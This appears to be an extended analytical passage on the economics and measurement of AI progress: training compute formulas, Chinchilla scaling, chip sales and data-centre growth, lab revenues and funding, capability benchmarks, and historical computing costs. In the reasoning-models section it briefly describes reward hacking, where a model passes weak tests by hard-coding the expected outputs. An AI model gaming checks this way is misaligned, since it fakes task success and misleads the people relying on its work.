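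The total amount of computation follows from the size of the network and the amount of text. As in LeCun's digit readers, training takes six operations per connection for each example, two of them in the forward pass. A transformer uses each weight about once per token, so with *N* weights and *D* training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out the computation of attention scores, which is usually a small part of the total. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

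Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computing on size. With ten times as much compute, a developer should train a network about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the OpenAI group had not adapted to the length of each run. One of their fits is

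L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no network can remove. The other two terms are the error from having too few weights and the error from having too little text. DeepMind tested the conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
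| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Error from too few weights | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from too little text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total error | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which is about 1.2 million times as many as AlexNet took. A single H100 chip running at top speed would need almost 19 years to do the same training.

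Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions in a broad knowledge test correctly, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher, even though the predicted gain looks tiny. It also had a quarter of the weights, so it took much less computation to run. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the published constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well, but their corrected version still supports the main practical rule of about 20 tokens per weight. A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts average error on text, and nobody can reliably work out from that which tasks a model will be able to do.

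### Reasoning models

Text from the web contains many wrong answers and skipped steps, so a network that predicts it well will not necessarily solve problems well. Developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This works best on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as calculations with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

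Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. If right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely in proportion to 0.75 and those of the wrong solutions less likely in proportion to 0.25. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

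AlphaGo Zero had learned in a similar way, with the rules of Go as the checker. The approach also works beyond games, in mathematics and programming, but there is no such checker for an essay or a business plan. A checker can also have loopholes. If the tests for a program try only three inputs, a model can pass them by storing the three expected outputs in the program.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models write out long working before they answer, and accuracy on hard problems tends to rise with the amount of working. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and 7 × 10^15 for one of 50,000. A model can also attempt a problem several times. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a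 checker can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent attempts will solve the problem about 88 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes.

These methods make training compute a less complete measure of what developers put into a model. The 6ND formula covers next-word training but not the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and no training total includes the computation used to answer questions. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*, reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. It also reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

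### Growth in training compute and chip sales

Most of these growth rates come from the 5 November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard. The last row comes from Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, which gives a doubling time of seven months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | not stated |
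| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar, after inflation | 1.49-fold | 2023 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | August 2024 |

The rows are reasonably consistent. If spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and the compute each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, training compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from larger budgets.

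Chip performance per dollar barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the total amount spent on them, so a better chip has little effect on the trend until customers buy it in volume.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. That year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power sold each quarter grew about 6-fold a year. An analysis that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026 found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs between July and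 September, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds on low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Manufacturers seldom publish unit sales, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes all its sales figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates unit sales from the companies' revenue.

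Evidence on individual training runs has become scarcer. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 850 times Chinchilla's total, is still the largest published estimate. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that data on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are limited after early 2025. Outsiders have largely been unable to estimate the training compute of 2026's closed models, so the 5-fold trend is based mainly on data from older systems.

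SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running at a third of its top speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a single training run, eight or nine times the estimate for Grok 4. It is unknown whether anyone has trained a model on that scale.

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The researcher You converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips was still only about 10 to 15 per cent.

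### Capital expenditure

Four companies account for most of the data-centre spending that investors follow. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) give the companies' results for July to September 2026. The full-year plans are the companies' own guidance, collected by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald. The table is in billions of current dollars.

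| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 207 | about −26 | 720–740 |

The same four companies spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives a slightly higher figure for the 2026 quarter, over $210 billion, and calculates that this was 84 per cent of their spending in all of 2024. Their planned spending for 2026 is therefore almost three times the 2024 total.

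*AI capex boom* describes the $207 billion as AI-related, but the figure matches the companies' total capital expenditure, which also covers assets such as Amazon's warehouses. AI's share was probably large. According to Finance.ua, most of the money went to buying chips and building server sites.

In June Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. This happened for the four combined, so their free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative. They have been borrowing to cover the gap. With Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion.

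The plans for 2026 grew from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, and have hardly changed since. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta kept their guidance in October. Fitzgerald's more precise table shows that Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion, and that Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

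Bank of America's analysts think capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres.

### Laboratory revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. It submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on 2 November. The figures below come from two press reports on its filings, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

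| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic earned more revenue in each quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, when it earned $4.6 billion. Revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 per cent from the second to the third, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

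Anthropic's filing reports a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, more than three times its revenue. Most of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rises, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for the company. The filing also lists commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. These are future payments under contracts and leases, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing over the nine months, a little over half of its revenue.

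OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, reported on 1 October that revenue was nearing $70 billion a year. But Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, up about 50 per cent from the second quarter and equivalent to $40 billion a year. Growth during the quarter explains only part of the gap, since steady growth at that pace would bring the September rate to about $46 billion a year. The higher figure may count signed contracts or define revenue differently, so the quarterly figure is safer to use.

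According to the same report, OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares, so it was spending more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Computing is a large part of its spending. You cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Funding rounds

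Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. The sale price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the new investors bought only about 5 per cent of the company. The valuation is the sale price multiplied by the total number of shares, but Anthropic received money only for the shares it sold.

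OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Reports of a further round in November are based on unnamed sources. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, while Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, gives $15 billion. OpenAI had reportedly hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round.

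Many of the investors are also suppliers. OpenAI reported raising $110 billion in February, including $50 billion from Amazon, which rents it computers, and $30 billion from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Totals for funding rounds and for spending on computing therefore include some of the same dollars.

### Measures of capability

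MMLU, a widely used test of language models, went from difficult to too easy to be useful in about four years. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020 with almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent that year, Chinchilla 67.5 per cent in 2022, and GPT-4 86 per cent in March 2023. By 2024 the best models scored about 90 per cent, roughly the level its designers had estimated for human specialists.

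A higher score on MMLU would have meant little, because some of the answers in its answer key were wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.5 per cent of the questions contained errors. The questions and answers had also been on the web for years, so a model could have been trained on them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between one number for the model's capability, *c*, and one for the benchmark's difficulty, *d*:

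expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. Models from 2021 and 2026 may have no test in common, but a chain of models and tests in between puts them on the same scale.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

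The index has no natural zero, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80, and the points don't correspond to any particular amount of useful work. A single number also hides differences between subjects. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI models, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour in early 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

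Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon is the length of task that it completed about half the time. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. On the curve through those two points, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, so the model would complete about one in nine eight-hour tasks.

The best models have since completed some tasks that would take people far longer than one hour. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology software package by itself, which Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. But rebuilding an existing program is unusually well defined, because the original shows what the output should be. Most work that takes people weeks has vaguer goals. Timing people on enough long tasks is also slow and expensive, so the measure becomes less certain as models improve.

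### Power and memory

Power is the most visible constraint. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt each, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

More efficient chips somewhat reduce the demand for electricity. OpenAI's figures imply about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025. Its electricity needs still roughly tripled each year because its computing roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the power needed for the largest training runs was more than doubling every year and would reach several gigawatts by 2030. It has also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think. Developers could, for instance, divide a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects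 them to build larger single sites first.

Memory has been a tighter limit on chip production. As with AlexNet, a chip that handles inputs one at a time is mostly idle while it reads the weights from memory. To generate one token with a model of Chinchilla's size, at one byte per weight, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. When a chip serves many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

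AI chips use stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, the supply of this memory and of the equipment for joining it to the processor limited production in 2025, while processors were not in short supply. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Counting operations can miss some of the progress that comes from better memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

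### How long a training run can last

Training runs have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year, but a developer gains little by extending them indefinitely. A longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts *T* years. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*, its useful output is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

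Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 3-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these give a continuous growth rate *r* of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. The best length for a training run that must finish on a set date is 1 ÷ *r*, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A 12-month run finishing on the same day would achieve about 6 per cent less and take more chip time.

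On current trends, frontier training runs will reach this length in about May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. The range is wide partly because only 38 models have usable data. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold unless developers add chips faster.

They can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In his illustration, two companies that start with a 20 per cent share and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples, would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

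For computing power to grow 4-fold a year from that point, chip production would have to grow at a similar rate. With performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. It would pass $7 trillion in 2029 if it started from the $1 trillion that You suggests for 2027. He thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. If spending levelled off, companies could still add chips for years and replace old chips with better ones, so computing power would keep growing, but more slowly.

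## Seventy years side by side: how much came from chips, money and algorithms

Nordhaus (2007) estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computing improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion from pencil-and-paper calculation in 1850 to the machines of 2006. Almost all of the gain came after 1945. Progress in AI has come from cheaper machines, larger budgets and better algorithms, and their relative contributions have changed a good deal.

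### The price of a computation

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected the speeds and costs of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1, roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured the earliest machines by addition time alone, computers up to about 1975 by formulas that also count memory and word length, and later ones by benchmark tests made up of real programs. He then linked these measures into one series.

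He calculated each machine's cost as if its owner rented it out. He assumed annual charges of 10 per cent for interest and 10 per cent for depreciation, and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus running costs.

His result varies widely mostly because it depends on the measure used. In the main table, speed rises 2-trillion-fold, price falls 7-trillion-fold relative to other goods, and price falls 73-trillion-fold relative to wages. The two price figures differ by a factor of ten because an hour of work in 2006 bought about ten times as much as in 1850.

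A series that joins several different measures could accumulate large errors over 150 years, so Nordhaus tested it. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the linked series' estimate of 410 billion, so the links introduced little error for arithmetic. The data from before 1945 are much less reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

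Progress was uneven. In *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft covering 107 machines, Nordhaus (2001) found that progress was slow in the 1960s and 1970s. AI Impacts gives his rates as under 30 per cent a year in those decades and about 80 per cent a year after 1980. The 2007 paper, which covers more than twice as many machines, places the slowest period between 1975 and 1985. Nordhaus could not determine the timing or the cause, but he found in every version that progress sped up in the 1980s.

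Hardware improved fastest between 1985 and 1995, but the expert-systems boom collapsed in the same decade. Cheap computing was clearly not enough to sustain AI funding.

### Processors and AI chips since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 using chip prices and a standard set of benchmark tests. They found that the price of computing on ordinary processors fell more slowly after 2005 and hardly at all after 2015.

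The paper's rates need converting because its regressions use base-10 logarithms but it prints the coefficients as percentages. The printed fall in cost of 1.4 per cent a year after 2015 therefore means computing per dollar grew by a factor of 10^0.014 a year, or about 3 per cent. The same conversion gives a total gain of about 93-fold from 2000 to 2022, which matches the paper's statement that costs fell by two orders of magnitude.

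The 3 per cent figure is an average of very different results. Computing per dollar rose by between 6 and 12 per cent a year after 2015 on three of the four tests, but fell on the fourth, which times a single floating-point task. It rose faster for graphics processors than for ordinary ones, at 21 per cent a year, though this too was a slowdown. When Coyle and Hampton combined both kinds of chip, their estimate ranged from 4 to 21 per cent a year, depending on how quickly they assumed users had switched to graphics processors.

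The newest data, for AI chips, show much faster gains in computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. It also compares two Nvidia chips launched about nine years apart. After inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing. That is also a gain of 49 per cent a year.

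| Hardware | Period | Computing per dollar, growth per year | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computers | 1945–1955 | 57% | 91-fold |
| Whole computers | 1955–1965 | 53% | 70-fold |
| Whole computers | 1965–1975 | 44% | 38-fold |
| Whole computers | 1975–1985 | 24% | 9-fold |
| Whole computers | 1985–1995 | 110% | 1,700-fold |
| Whole computers | 1995–2006 | 84% | 440-fold |
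| Ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 23% | 8-fold |
| Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 3% | 1.4-fold |
| Graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 39% | 27-fold |
| Graphics processors | 2015–2022 | 21% | 6-fold |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 54-fold |

Part of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from their different units. Coyle and Hampton counted arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's top speed by the number of bits it handles, which fully counts circuits that do only low-precision matrix arithmetic. Neural networks can use those circuits, but most other programs cannot.

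The 49 per cent also includes some chips at a favourable price. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturers for the TPU, whereas Nvidia's price includes a large profit.

If the figures are taken at face value, AI chips are improving by about 45 per cent a year. That matches the average rate for computers between 1945 and 1980 but is slower than the rate for personal computers in the 1990s. The recent jump in training compute therefore needs another explanation.

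### The decades in one table

The next table puts the main series side by side. Funding is in 2025 dollars, except for the last entry.

| Decade | Speed of a leading machine (FLOP/s) | Computations per 2006 dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | AI funding, with its kind | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.5 × 10^3 (JOHNNIAC, multiplications) | 1.3 × 10^6 | 10^5 (trend) | $89,000, one foundation grant (1956) | Search |
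| 1960s | 3 × 10^6 (CDC 6600) | 3 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 (trend) | $8 million a year, ARPA money for AI at MIT | Search with heuristics |
| 1970s | 1.6 × 10^8 (Cray-1) | 1.7 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^8 (trend) | $22 million a year, DARPA's speech programme | Search, then hand-written knowledge |
| 1980s | 1.9 × 10^9 (Cray-2) | 2.1 × 10^10 | 10^10 (trend) | $746 million, all federal AI research (1988) | Expert systems |
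| 1990s | 6 × 10^10 (CM-5, 1993) | 4.8 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 (trend) | $127 million, one applied DARPA programme (1995) | Statistical learning |
| 2000s | 2.8 × 10^14 (Blue Gene/L, 2006) | 7.3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 (trend) | No comparable figure | Statistical learning |
| 2010s | 1.5 × 10^17 (Summit) | No comparable figure | 1.5 × 10^23 (AlphaGo Zero) | $980 million, DeepMind's yearly costs (2018) | Deep learning |
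| 2020s | 1.5 × 10^21 (Colossus 2, low precision) | No comparable figure | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | $720–740 billion, planned capital expenditure of four companies (2026 dollars) | Large transformers |

The funding column cannot be read as a trend over time, because almost every row lists a different kind of funding. For each decade, it shows only the largest surviving figure whose meaning is clear.

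The computations-per-dollar column shows the median machine in Nordhaus's data and stops in 2006. His printed cost for the 1950s is 100 times too high to match his own growth rates, evidently because of a misprint, so the table uses a corrected figure.

No reliable record exists of the largest training run in each decade before 2010. The entries marked "trend" are mid-decade points on the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to well-known systems, so larger runs may have existed. LeCun's digit readers of 1989 and 1998 fall close to that line. AlphaGo Zero is included here, although Epoch AI leaves it and AlphaGo Master out of its trend for frontier models because most of their computing went into simulating games to produce training data.

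Dividing training compute by machine speed shows how researchers' access to computing changed. At full speed, the leading machines of the 1960s to the 1990s would have finished a typical training run of their decade in one to ten seconds. Blue Gene/L would have finished a typical run of the 2000s in about a tenth of a second. AlphaGo Zero's training would have taken Summit 11 days, and Grok 4's would take Colossus 2 nearly four days.

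The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the later entries are the largest known runs and the earlier ones are typical. But even a run 1,000 times larger than the trend would have taken Blue Gene/L less than two minutes. For fifty years, AI researchers trained their models on a tiny fraction of the best computing power available. After 2010, companies began to build the largest machines for AI, and training compute could grow much faster than the machines.

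### Federal grants and data centres in constant dollars

The US government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988. Four companies plan capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, about 2,700 times as much before adjusting for inflation. In 2025 dollars, the government's spending was $746 million and the companies' plans come to about $710 billion, assuming prices have risen by 3 per cent since 2025. That reduces the ratio to about 950.

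The arithmetic behind that number is correct, but it compares different kinds of spending. The 1988 federal total covers research salaries and development contracts, while the 2026 total covers chips and buildings that mostly serve customers. The federal total also leaves out what companies spent on AI in 1988, and the 2026 total leaves out the salaries of the people who develop the models.

Comparisons within one kind of money give very different answers:

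- Government research: US civilian agencies requested $974 million for AI for the 2020 fiscal year, or about $1.2 billion in 2025 dollars. That is 1.6 times the 1988 total, even though the 1988 total includes military programmes.
- Specialised hardware: customers spent $200 million on Lisp machines in 1986, or about $590 million in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $196 billion of AI chips sold in 2025, about 330 times as much.

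The hardware comparison is probably the fairest measure of how much the industry has grown. It still slightly understates growth since the 1980s, because a Lisp machine was a complete computer, while the chip figures exclude the rest of the server.

### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI measured how fast chip speed, the number of chips and the length of training runs have each grown since 2018 among the ten largest models of their day. Training compute is the product of these three, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

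| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 0.34 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 0.43 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65 | 1.29 | 100% |

The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers disclose different facts about different models, so each row covers a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. Developers may also be using their chips more fully, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

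Together, the first two rows imply that the machines used for training became 2.4 times as fast each year. A separate Epoch AI record offers a partial check, showing that the leading AI supercomputers have become 2.5 times as fast each year since 2019.

This split does not separate technology from money, because a faster chip isn't necessarily a cheaper way to compute. Separating them requires comparing the growth in spending with the growth in computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI's current figures, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and computing per dollar rises 1.49-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76 per cent of the growth in computing used for training, and cheaper computing accounts for 24 per cent.

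Money's share is smaller under an older estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent range of 2.0 to 3.1. With compute growing 4.17-fold a year, money's share is 61 per cent.

Cheaper computing drove most or all of the growth in training compute before 2010, but only a quarter to two fifths of it recently. In the earlier period, training compute grew by about 48 per cent a year. Nordhaus's figures show computing per dollar growing by 57 per cent a year from 1945 to 2006, so the cost of a typical run could have fallen. Sandberg and Bostrom found slower growth in FLOP/s per dollar, about 35 per cent a year, but even that would explain roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute.

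### How researchers measure better algorithms

An algorithm improves when it reaches the same result with less computation. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the earliest broad study of such improvement in AI. She gathered existing records on logic puzzles called satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and scheduling, and machine learning.

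Grace concluded that gains from algorithms were typically 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for half to two thirds of the total. Her records were noisy, and some exaggerate the role of algorithms. For example, software in one branch of optimisation roughly doubled in speed every year, but people had drawn attention to that branch because it had done so well.

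Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used a cleaner design in 2020. They measured how much computing later networks needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The computing needed had halved about every 16 months, a rate that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares with a doubling every two years under Moore's law. Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

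Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards one target, which had become easy by 2019. Later studies fitted formulas to many models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for ImageNet in 2022 and found that the computing required halved every 9 months. Their 95 per cent range was 4 to 25 months, so their result is consistent with Hernandez and Brown's slower estimate.

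For language, Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They adapted a scaling law so that the same computing could count for more in later years. In simplified form, a model trained *t* years after the start with compute *C* performs as if it had

effective compute = C × g^t

The value of *g* that best fits the data is the yearly gain from algorithms. The best estimate is that the required computing halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

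Under this approach, "algorithms" means all the progress that growth in computing does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after they have counted labour and machinery. The remainder includes improvements in data quality, because replacing bad text with good text takes no extra computing. Training datasets have also grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but that growth counts as compute because training on more text takes more computing.

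Estimates have spread further apart since 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites later work by Ho and colleagues that found a gain of about 6-fold a year across many benchmarks. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest compounds to 243-fold and the highest to almost 800 million-fold, so these studies almost certainly measure different things.

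*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated algorithmic progress from the price users paid over time to get a given benchmark score from a model. That price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After allowing for both, the researchers attributed a gain of about 3-fold a year to algorithms, close to the result from training compute.

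### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tested this by training models with and without particular improvements. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the tested improvements accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and other improvements described in the literature added less than another 10-fold gain.

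Much of the missing gain came from the change to transformers. The group compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

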